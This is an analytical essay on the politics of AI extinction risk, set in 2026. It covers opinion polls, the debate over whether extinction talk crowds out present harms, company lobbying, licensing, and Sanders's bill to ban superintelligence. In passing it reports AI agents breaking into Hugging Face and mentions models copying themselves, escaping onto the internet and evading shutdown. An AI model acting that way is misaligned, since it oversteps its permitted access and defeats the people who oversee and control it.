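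The timing of concern gives the elite-cue explanation more support. Britons became much more worried in the year famous scientists began to warn of extinction. American concern was high just after the pause letter and lower by the end of 2024, when such warnings got less attention. But people may have been reacting to ChatGPT, which was also new in 2023.

Evidence that lawmakers follow voters is weaker for AI than for politics in general, and even the general evidence is disputed. In 2014, Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page compared 1,779 proposed policy changes with American opinion. They found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect after accounting for what the wealthy and organised interests wanted. Average citizens still often got their way, because they often wanted the same things as the wealthy. The study pooled obscure issues with famous ones, so it is weaker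 evidence about the few issues that voters follow closely. On AI, Schiff's study found that Congress followed the public only on economics.

The first members of Congress to react to Coxon in September 2026 did so a week before Politico published its results, so they were not responding to a measured change in opinion. They may have been guessing at a change, and so may the candidates who were competing by October to look tougher on AI safety.

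That need not be a mistake. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it in 2022. Opinion on AI might harden just as fast if a danger people now accept in the abstract began to affect them, and a politician who waited for Gallup's 1 percent to rise would be late. Jain does not claim to know whether this will happen, and thinks anyone who claims to know the political implications is lying.

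## Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Many critics of the AI industry wish extinction had never become a political subject. Attention is limited, as Hilgartner and Bosk pointed out, so a committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend it on software that screens job applicants or on police use of face recognition. Those systems already harm people, few of whom could get a meeting with a minister. Talk of extinction also flatters the companies, because it implies that their products are extraordinarily powerful and makes the people who built them seem the natural experts on how to control them.

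Hanna and Bender's *Theoretical AI Harms Are a Distraction* argued that research and policy should focus on stopping people from using AI to hurt others. Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, was still making the argument in May 2026, when she told the BBC that companies point to doomsday so that nobody minds "the environmental destruction and the labour exploitation" (Tech Policy Lab, *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says*, 2026). In *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026), an episode of their podcast from the same month, Bender and Hanna criticised Bernie Sanders's panel on the existential threat from AI.

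*Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper by Müller and Spielkamp for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, explains how the risk of extinction can crowd out all other concerns. They object to multiplying a small probability by an enormous loss. A one-in-1,000 chance of killing eight billion people comes to eight million expected deaths, before counting anyone not yet born. Discrimination in hiring looks negligible by comparison, and the calculation leaves out the right to equal treatment entirely. Müller and Spielkamp take long-term risks seriously, but they reject arithmetic that always ranks those risks first. Their argument applies better to the philosophers they quote than to legislators, who rarely rank problems by expected deaths.

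AI Now Institute's *The AGI Mythology* also complains about who counts as an expert. Nurses know how AI affects patient care, and parents have views on face recognition in schools, but a debate about AGI leaves both with little to say. Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* makes the same complaint about coverage of Jacob Coxon's resignation, saying that broadcasters deferred to people who build AI and ignored critics or put them in the "sceptics box".

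*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) tries to explain why such talk doesn't fade. It argues that ordinary hype collapses when a product disappoints, while "deep hype" keeps attracting money and attention because it concerns a future so distant and vague that almost nobody can check its promises. The paper treats warnings of extinction as part of this hype, and argues that the hype displaces concern about biased algorithms, environmental damage and lost jobs. But it analyses statements by AI leaders and does not measure how much attention those problems lost. Some of the forecasts it quotes will also be easy to check, despite its claim about deep hype. Shane Legg of DeepMind gave even odds of AGI by 2028, and Demis Hassabis expects it to begin in 2030.

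### Displacement, capture and falsity

Critics often combine three claims: that talk of extinction takes attention from present harms (displacement), that companies use such talk to get the rules they want (capture), and that the risk isn't real (falsity). Each could be true without the others. An asteroid on course for Earth would rightly take attention from other subjects. A company can also exploit a real danger, as arms manufacturers do in wartime.

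*Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) calls the case for existential risk mainly an ideological distraction, on the grounds that nobody had yet observed sustained self-improvement, strategic awareness or intractable misalignment. Even if this were right, it would not show that the case had distracted anyone. The paper's evidence also predates July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and its description of AI models as "narrow" is now outdated. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, more clearly separates whether predictions of extinction are right from whether discussing them does harm. He rejects the prediction of extinction by 2030 and thinks dwelling on it has made matters worse, but he values Coxon's account of what people inside the companies believe.

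Whether it would be bad for talk of extinction to crowd out present harms depends on the size of the extinction risk. If the risk is negligible, any hearing on it is a waste of time, but if Evan Hubinger's figure of more than 10 percent is about right, legislatures spend far too little time on it. People who disagree about the risk can still find out whether present harms get less attention because of such talk.

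### Experiments on readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three online experiments in 2024 and registered their hypotheses in advance. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with short opening texts about extinction, another read five about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style the same across groups. Across the three experiments, participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

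The headlines about extinction led people to rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, which people still considered much more likely than extinction. In February, people who read the extinction headlines rated AI as slightly more capable of causing present harms than the control group did.

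One result did suggest crowding out. In May, the extinction headlines lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though this narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. In June the same measure rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance, and the June figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. But the June experiment included no Britons, who may respond differently. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes was more cautious than the paper's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

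These experiments are good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people care less about bias. But the objection is mainly about competition for limited attention and resources, which rating scales don't capture because a participant can give every danger a high score. The control group also read nothing, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about a faulty benefits algorithm, and readers may never hear about the algorithm. Survey experiments can't detect this displacement, or show how a committee chair allocates the year's hearings or a regulator allocates its budget.

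Records of what institutions did could show whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms. A researcher could count stories about face recognition and hiring software before and after Coxon's resignation, which few editors could have planned for, and compare outlets that covered him heavily with outlets that hardly mentioned him. The same method would work for hearings and bills. Any effect on budgets would take several years to appear. The number of stories about present harms would matter as well as their share of AI coverage. If a newspaper went from 20 AI stories a month, with 10 about present harms, to 60 a month, with 20 about present harms, the share would fall from a half to a third but the number would double.

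### Policy, grants and news coverage

The existing evidence on institutions is cruder. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break the distraction argument into premises. The argument is that talk of extinction increases hype and investment, lets executives dominate policy debates and companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for the future, and that these effects together distract from present harms. For each effect, they ask whether it exists, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would distract anyone.

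Investment in generative AI grew almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but Uuk and his co-authors think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for this than talk of extinction. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's bill on catastrophic risks while signing others on deepfakes. They concede that some trade-offs are real, since cleaning bias out of training data may do nothing to prevent loss of control. Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 pause letter, so he has a stake in the answer.

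Much of their evidence comes from a 2023 review by Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the people worried about extinction. The review covers policy, web searches, social media followings and grants, and makes a comparison with environmentalism. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, $570,000 over five years. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, about four times as much per year. Interest in extinction had no clear effect on searches for most of the topics and critics Grunewald tracked, though it seemed to reduce searches for copyright a little.

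Grunewald considered each of these strands of evidence weak, and all of them are confounded by ChatGPT, which raised interest in everything to do with AI. Critics of present harms could have gained attention while still getting less than they would have without the warnings about extinction. The review also ends in 2023, and because foundations often take months to decide on a grant, it may have missed later effects on funding.

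The strongest evidence that talk of extinction crowds out present harms comes from Britain in autumn 2023. Three of the Bletchley summit's four round tables on risks dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and the fourth dealt with democracy, rights and fairness. The government had also just dismissed its independent advisers on public bodies' use of algorithms, though the timing doesn't prove that the summit was the reason. But *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the House of Lords considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers.

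News coverage gives little support to the claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) used an AI model to sort 16,312 English-language articles about AI's harms, published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. About half (50.6 percent) mentioned societal risks such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9 percent mentioned legal risks and rights, including privacy and discrimination. Only 7.2 percent mentioned existential risks. Existential risks came up more often in right-leaning outlets (9.1 percent) than in left-leaning ones (6.8 percent). These numbers are approximate, because the model put about 15 percent of a checked sample in a plainly wrong category, and many articles behind paywalls are missing.

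The same researchers compared six countries' news coverage in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025). The table gives the share of each country's articles on AI's harms that mentioned each of three kinds of risk.

| Country | Jobs, inequality and environment | Fraud, disinformation and other misuse | Discrimination and toxic content |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% |
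| Britain | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% |
| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% |

The study did not count extinction separately but grouped it with ordinary technical failures. This combined category appeared in 20 percent of American articles. Within it, left-leaning outlets wrote mostly about chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-leaning outlets wrote about the end of humanity.

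Existential risk appeared in one article in 14, too few to have taken over the news. But both studies pool nearly three years of articles, which could hide a few weeks in 2023 when extinction pushed other stories out. They also end long before September 2026. Critics could fairly point out that existential risk got almost four times as many articles as environmental harm, at 1.9 percent, although this doesn't show that one took space from the other. In Sweden, where Bruinsma and colleagues followed opinion pieces over time, most of the additional articles in 2023 were about short-term risks.

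### What the companies supported and opposed

One version of the capture claim is that warnings of extinction are marketing. Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) and Serazio's *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) both argue that such warnings advertise the technology's power. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports that many people took Hubinger's post for either a blunder or "fear marketing" before a share sale that could value Anthropic at $2 trillion. Big Technology's *It’s Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that the warnings were a massive failure as marketing, because they led politicians to call for hearings and pauses just when the companies needed to grow. Both sides may be partly right, since the same warning can convince an investor that a product is powerful and a senator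 that it needs restraining, but neither reaction shows whether the speaker was sincere.

The companies' record on regulation is better evidence. Sam Altman's call for licences in May 2023 fits the capture claim well, since OpenAI could afford a licence more easily than a start-up. But he later abandoned the idea. If the companies had been spreading fear of extinction to get protective rules, they should have welcomed SB 1047, California's bill on catastrophic risks, but OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic gave it cautious support after pressing for changes. OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman later helped fund Leading the Future, which campaigns against strict regulation.

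The distraction argument can also serve companies' interests. Swoboda and colleagues note that Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical of speculative, futuristic predictions. Meta was lobbying against strict safety rules around that time.

Anthropic's motives are the hardest of any company's to judge, because it has paid for campaigns in favour of tighter rules. Sincere fear could explain this, as could a wish for rules that rivals would find harder to meet. Its reaction to a rule that burdened it more than its rivals would help to distinguish the two motives.

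A weaker form of the capture claim is better supported. Companies have been more willing to accept voluntary promises about future dangers than binding duties, and a promise to test for catastrophe costs much less than liability for harm a product is already doing. Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient worry because it doesn't threaten current business models. Safety research and pledges don't threaten them, but a pause or a slowdown would, as the fall in Nvidia's shares after Dario Amodei's September essay suggests.

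### The opposite complaint

People who fear loss of control often complain that jobs, chatbots and China crowd out their subject. They can point to the first Senate hearing, where a quotation about the end of humanity led to a conversation about employment, and to the small share of news articles about existential risk. Campaigners who follow Trippenbach and colleagues in talking about more immediate harms may also win support for the wrong law, since a rule about what chatbots may say to children won't stop an agent from copying itself to another company's computers. Incident reporting, outside audits and liability could help with both kinds of harm, so the two concerns conflict more over some policies than others.

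Both camps criticize the rivalry with China. People worried about loss of control object that it makes any slowdown look like surrender. The AI Now Institute argues that talk of existential risk feeds the rivalry by making AI seem too dangerous for China to have, which encourages export controls.

The summits are a rough test of both complaints. If talk of extinction had been crowding out present harms, those harms should have received more attention once governments lost interest in extinction. They received little in Paris or New Delhi, where governments focused mostly on investment and access to AI.

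## Which AI policies politicians will now defend, compared with 2023

The Mackinac Center locates the Overton window by ordering every policy in a field from one extreme to the other and seeing which ones politicians champion. For advanced AI, the range could run from no new rules to a ban on superintelligence. The table names some American officeholders and company heads who defended each policy in 2023, in 2025 and in the last four months of 2026. A dash means that no leading figure was clearly defending the policy, though some people may still have supported it.

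| Policy | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new rules | Marc Andreessen, venture capitalist | Ted Cruz | Donald Trump, in mid-September |
| Voluntary commitments | Joe Biden, with seven companies | Sam Altman and Brad Smith, for standards written by industry | Trump, from late September; Mike Johnson |
| Mandatory reporting | Biden | Gavin Newsom, Dario Amodei | Newsom, whose 2025 law is in force |
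| Independent testing | Altman | Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal | Amy Klobuchar, Cruz, Chris Van Hollen |
| Licensing or prior approval | Altman, Lindsey Graham, Hawley, Blumenthal | – | Bernie Sanders, Greg Casar |
| Required shutdown ability | Smith, for critical infrastructure | – | Ro Khanna; Trump had also said he favoured it |
| A pause | Elon Musk | Sanders, for new data centres only | Sanders, Casar, Van Hollen |
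| A ban on superintelligence | – | – | Sanders, Casar |

Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill of September 2025 would have required companies to submit advanced models to the Energy Department for testing.

Between 2023 and 2025, politicians stopped defending the strictest AI policies. By late 2026, some were defending strict policies again, including some stricter than any defended before. Support for permissive policies also grew. When Sanders proposed a ban, which would need the president's signature, the president was attacking the whole push to limit AI.

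Trump is also hard to place on a single scale. According to Hindustan Times, he had said he favoured "kill switches" for shutting down dangerous AI systems, although he opposed several milder rules. Some policies don't fit on the scale. *You should update on how DC is talking about AI* (Abby Babby, 2025) reports that Raja Krishnamoorthi announced an AGI Safety Act in June 2025 that would require AI to follow human values. Such a law could be a formality or close to a ban, depending on what proof of compliance a regulator would accept.

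A policy isn't necessarily safe for most politicians to defend just because one of them does. Sanders has won elections in Vermont for decades while calling himself a socialist, so his staying in office is weak evidence of what a senator from Ohio could safely propose.

### From laughter to "scary stuff"

The White House transcript of 30 March 2023 confirms that people laughed at the question about extinction, though the reporter asked it partly to get a laugh. He read out the prediction that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked the press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, if she agreed that this did "not sound good". She complimented his delivery and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way. The laughter is good evidence that the subject was awkward, but not that the administration opposed regulation, since Biden issued his executive order on AI seven months later.

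Cruz moved further than Biden's officials had. In May 2025 he warned that "standards" was often a code word for regulations. In September 2026 he called AI risk "scary stuff" and said he hoped to make progress on Klobuchar's bill, which would require developers to test their models with government experts. But that bill deals with nuclear and biological threats, where the usual fear is that people will misuse AI, so his support doesn't show that he had come to fear losing control of AI.

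### How licensing lost its best-known supporter

At the Senate hearing of May 2023, John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what they would do if they were king or queen for a day. According to the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Altman said he would create an agency to license any AI effort above a certain level of capability, with the power to revoke licences. Before release, a model would have to pass tests for dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and escaping onto the internet. Independent experts would check the results.

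Graham, a South Carolina Republican, had already compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody can build a plant without a licence. Gary Marcus wanted a safety review like the one for new drugs. IBM's Christina Montgomery disagreed. She preferred rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and saw no need for a new agency. Graham told her he couldn't understand how she could say that about perhaps the most transformative technology ever.

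Altman did not want to regulate small companies and researchers. He said the easiest dividing line was the amount of computing power that went into a model, but he preferred one based on what the model could do, such as helping to create new biological agents. The following week OpenAI went further and proposed an international authority for superintelligence projects that could inspect systems and restrict their deployment, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

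By 2024 some legislators, including Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte, had become less receptive to strict rules. When Cruz asked Altman in May 2025 how harmful it would be to create a "heavy-handed prior approval" process like Europe's, Altman replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Brad Smith of Microsoft also warned against pre-approval. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, said he didn't think anyone, even on his side, was proposing European-style pre-approval, according to Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*.

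Cruz had worded his question so that it was easy to agree with. Altman could have replied that a licence for only the few most capable models would be different, but in his answer he did not mention the licence he had proposed. He told Schatz that self-regulation was not enough, but said he had become more afraid of policy going too far as he had "learned more about how the world works". The Independent reports that he wanted one "light touch" federal framework.

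Altman may have meant this, but the blogger thezvi guessed in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing* that he was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. The mood had changed in Washington and elsewhere. In the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *When Did Common Sense AI Policy Become Radical?* (2026), a member of Canada's AI strategy task force writes that only four of the task force's 30 members focused on safety, while the rest were there to talk about growth.

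The reversal looks odder given that Altman said in 2023 that a licence was meant for the approach to AGI, not for the models of the time. He was answering Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat who doubted that anyone could design a workable licence, and he thought AGI might take a long while. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its new model, Astra, might qualify as AGI, according to NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026). If it does, Altman's condition for needing a licence was met after he had stopped asking for one.

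Astra instead went through a voluntary government review, which Altman called a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). In November he and Brockman suggested that companies show they have adequate safeguards before exceeding agreed limits on capability. This closely resembles a licence, except that the companies would agree on the limits among themselves.

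### What Sanders wants to ban

Sanders announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September with Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. The bill would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause work on the most advanced AI until a new cabinet-level department wrote safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before deployment, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

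Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, similar to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face a "corporate death penalty", meaning forced dissolution. According to the press release, published by Orlando Advocate as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the United States would also seek a worldwide ban through treaties, alliances and export controls.

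How much the ban covers would depend on the definition of superintelligence. A summary quoted in MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) defines it to include systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. That is close to the usual meaning of AGI, so the ban might outlaw a model already on sale. The later press release uses a higher threshold, AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains". Under either definition, somebody would have to decide which domains count and how to measure performance in them.

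The release also covers any AI with "sufficient capabilities to destroy or disempower humanity", even if it doesn't outperform people at most tasks. This definition is closer to what Sanders fears, but no regulator can test for those capabilities directly. Inspectors would have to look for warning signs, such as an ability to evade shutdown commands, which the bill would also prohibit.

Several people who build AI support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said that superintelligence might turn out very well or very badly and that people should not be taking the gamble, according to the Los Angeles Times. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind who spoke for himself, thought an existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. However, a few signatures don't show what most of their colleagues think.

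### Whether a ban makes testing look moderate

A bill with no chance of passing can still change how people see other bills. A requirement to test models might seem mild next to a 20-year prison sentence. Opponents of testing might instead use the bill to persuade people that everyone who wants testing secretly wants a ban. Researchers call the more extreme part of a movement its radical flank, and they have long disagreed about whether it helps or hurts the moderates.

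*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 people. Participants read about one activist group, then about a second, moderate group that was described the same way to everyone. The researchers varied the first group's agenda and tactics separately. In the animal rights experiment, the moderate agenda was to improve factory farms, and the radical one was to end all human consumption of animals. The moderate tactics were peaceful demonstrations and teach-ins, and the radical ones included dousing meat trucks with blood.

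When the first group used radical tactics, support for the second rose from 5.01 to 5.25. In a similar experiment on climate activism, which used a different scale, support rose from 69.3 to 73.2. Both effects are small, at about a seventh of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen person who read about radical tactics would be more supportive than one who read about moderate tactics about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if the tactics made no difference.

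In the animal-rights experiment, a radical agenda had no clear effect on support for the moderates. Sanders has a radical agenda and entirely conventional tactics, so the closest comparison is with the cases in which the first group only demonstrated peacefully. In those cases, support for the second, moderate group averaged 4.90 when the first group's agenda was moderate and 5.12 when it was radical, a difference small enough to be chance. Support for the first group itself fell from 4.46 to 2.53 when its agenda was radical.

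The experiments give little reason to expect a ban proposal to help or hurt testing rules much. Simpson and his co-authors also warn that reading about both groups in quick succession may make people more likely to contrast them. In real politics, opponents have time to link the two. Other experiments by two of the same researchers, described by the Stanford Graduate School of Business, found that extreme protest made people identify less with the cause. An extreme tactic could therefore help the moderates while shrinking the movement as a whole.

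In July 2023, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed a pause in AI development as unrealistic while working towards licences for AI companies, which looked like the practical alternative.

In September 2026, by contrast, Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs an advocacy group supporting the president's AI agenda, treated testing, lawsuits and a ban as one campaign. He said calls for government regulation and liability were "naked political activism" and had nothing to do with safety.

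Opponents were already portraying mild AI policies as threatening before they had a proposed ban to point to. In May 2025 Cruz called even guidance documents approved by industry "a wolf in sheep's clothing". Sixteen months later, after Sanders had proposed a ban, Cruz was hoping to pass a testing bill. That fits the idea that radical proposals make moderate ones more acceptable, but the break-in at Hugging Face and Jacob Coxon's resignation explain the change at least as well. A fairer test would tell a random half of survey respondents about the ban, then ask all of them about mandatory testing.

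Campaigners have had to guess which AI policies politicians would defend. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, says that many policy experts warned against raising extinction, superintelligence or binding rules with politicians because these were too far outside the Overton window. Alfour, who devised the campaign group ControlAI's plan for approaching lawmakers directly, argues that most lawmakers had simply never heard the case. That autumn many politicians did talk about extinction, which suggests the experts were too cautious by then, though not necessarily in 2023.

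### Sanders, Bannon and the parties

On 15 September 2026 Sanders and Steve Bannon, Trump's former chief strategist, headlined a forum in Washington called the Pro-Human Assembly. They spoke separately, and both wanted to restrict AI, according to WYSO's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*. Sanders complained, Common Dreams reports, that a handful of the world's richest people were making nearly all the decisions about AI while the public had almost no say, a view that a populist on the right could share.

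Sanders and Bannon would find it harder to agree on a remedy, because Sanders wants a new federal department and Bannon became famous for promising the "deconstruction of the administrative state". Bannon has an audience but holds no office, so he can't vote on legislation. He may help the cause mainly by giving Republicans who fear AI someone to quote other than Sanders.

The party leaders were further apart. That week Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democrats' leader, called for "decisive congressional action" to slow things down. Johnson, the Republican speaker, said companies could slow down if they wanted to and didn't need the government to tell them to.

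Voters may not have divided in the same way. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that political ideology did not predict support for regulating AI. But that result pools the countries, which could hide a split in the United States. It also rests on a general question about whether AI "requires regulation", to which people who want labels on fake images and people who want a ban on superintelligence can both say yes. The 2026 paper also came out in July, before Trump called the alarm a hoax.

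### China as a reason to hurry or to stop

Politicians have used competition with China to argue both for fewer AI rules and for more precautions. In 2023 Graham told Altman that the United States would never quite get AI right without doing something about China, and Altman agreed that some controls needed to apply globally. In 2025 Cruz cited China as a reason to have fewer rules. A month later Nathaniel Moran warned of the safety risk if China automated AI research. In September 2026 Johnson rejected a moratorium, saying America would lose its edge, while Van Hollen wanted urgent talks with Beijing.

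These positions depend partly on what people think the danger is. For those who fear that China will control the most powerful AI, slowing down is risky. Those who fear that nobody will be able to control it have reason to bargain with China, because winning the race would not protect them.

In May 2025 Altman thought the American lead in AI was "not a huge amount of time", which made any delay look risky. By September 2026 Trump was claiming a lead of at least a year. A longer lead should make a short slowdown less risky, but Trump cited it as a reason not to slow down.

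### "Super Intelligence" becomes the official name

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that the word "artificial" made AI "sound fake", and that the United States should call it super intelligence, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A week later, hours after a lunch with technology leaders about AI's risks, he signed an order requiring federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their letters, reports and websites. The order's full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

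The order defines Super Intelligence using federal law's existing definition of artificial intelligence. That definition covers machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which is broad enough to include a spam filter. The order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition.

Three years earlier, a politician who talked about superintelligence risked sounding like a science-fiction fan. Officials now have to use the word, but it no longer refers specifically to AI that far exceeds human ability, the meaning that made it alarming. An official who wants to warn colleagues about such AI must first explain that the warning isn't about the other software now called superintelligence. Trump adopted the term two weeks after calling the fear of AI a hoax. The acceptability of a word is therefore weak evidence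 about the acceptability of a policy.

Trump hasn't entirely dropped the older meaning of "superintelligence". "Sometimes it might be too super," he said on 4 December. "We have to be a little bit careful with that." Giella (2026) reports the remark in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, and also reports that Trump called people who still say "artificial intelligence" the enemy.

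Some Democrats rejected the new terminology. Newsom ordered California's agencies to keep saying "artificial intelligence". Lieu promised that from 2027 Congress would use "SI" only for a model close to or beyond "the high bar of super intelligence", which is roughly what the term meant before. Federal agencies have mostly adopted the new terminology, but when the Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", half of the 12 projects it listed from its Office of Science still had "AI" in their names.

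## Why attention has seldom become law

By early December 2026, senators were defending strict rules on advanced AI, but Congress had not passed a law requiring developers to guard against catastrophe. Alarm had risen after ChatGPT's release and again, much more sharply, in September 2026. Both times the White House acted without Congress, and the American rules that lasted came from states.

### From ChatGPT to the veto in California

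In September 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, began a series of nine closed forums on AI. His guests at the first included Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, and said afterwards that everyone had raised a hand. They could all agree because he hadn't specified the role. In May 2024 his bipartisan group recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on developing AI and on safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. The group left it to the Senate's committees to write laws, but the committees didn't get a law on advanced models through Congress.

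A House task force led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu published 89 recommendations in December 2024, less than three weeks before that Congress ended. President Biden's executive order came much sooner, in October 2023, because it didn't need a vote, but that also let Donald Trump revoke it on his first day back in office.

SB 1047 got furthest, passing California's legislature. The bill would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm from models that cost more than $100 million to train, and would have let the state's attorney general sue those who didn't. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, objecting that it regulated models based on their size and cost when a small model put to a dangerous use might do more harm.

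That December, the policy researcher Anton Leicht argued in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024) that the policy window ChatGPT had opened was too small for what advocates tried to do with it. A law against future dangers imposes burdens immediately but doesn't noticeably improve anyone's life in the near term, so advocates had to describe the dangers vividly. Officials remembered the dire scenarios but not the caveats, and advocates lost credibility when evidence suggested that the models of the time posed only a limited biological threat. Opponents of SB 1047 also got to know one another while fighting the bill. Leicht thought advocates should have used the window to build and protect AI safety institutes, which meet much less resistance, and left binding rules until the risks were more tangible.

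Leicht was right that the opposition would be better organised next time, as its election spending showed, but the rest of his argument has held up less well. California passed a narrower law a year after the veto, so the failed attempt had not prevented later legislation there and may have helped it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, the risks became about as tangible as Leicht could have asked for, but Congress still passed nothing.

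### Three weeks in September

When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar were already negotiating an AI bill with help from John Thune, the Republican majority leader. Semafor's *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (2026) considered it the most likely route to action that year. The negotiators wanted to give AI companies a duty of care, which would legally require them to take reasonable precautions, and to let the government block unsafe models. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that their draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

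By 11 September Congress was in a panic over AI, according to *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026). CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action* reported that a group of House Democrats had asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay the recess until the House passed safeguards. The House instead went home early, on 16 September, while the Senate stayed for two more weeks. On 29 September, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated".

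The only measure with a plausible chance of becoming law that month dealt with electricity bills. It would have required states to consider making data-centre owners pay for the extra power and infrastructure they need. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called it "relatively toothless". The House had passed it by 417 votes to 3, but Democrats stopped it in the Senate, where Schumer criticised it as "optional", according to KUNC's *Senate leaves a lot undone as it wraps up its work* (2026). The bill probably passed the House so easily because it required so little, which is also why Senate Democrats opposed it.

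### What stood in the way

The calendar was the most obvious obstacle. A bill normally needs a committee vote, floor time in both houses and a text that both accept. By the time the alarm peaked, the House had three or four days left, according to McDaniel, in *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI, the House*. Senators can skip most of the steps by unanimous consent, but a single objection can block this. John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, planned to seek unanimous consent for a bill requiring companies to keep a "kill switch" for their models. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that passing any AI bill before the midterms would otherwise be "impossible".

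But the shortage of time was partly a choice. McDaniel reports that Republicans wanted to campaign and to avoid some awkward votes, including one on impeaching the defence secretary. The Senate's extra fortnight made no difference. Lack of time explains why nothing passed in September, but not why no bill was ready two years after ChatGPT. Ordinary gridlock is part of the reason. Congress has not passed its regular spending bills in anything like the normal way since the 2019 fiscal year, and senators blocked a bill on children's online safety in the same week that the AI talks stalled.

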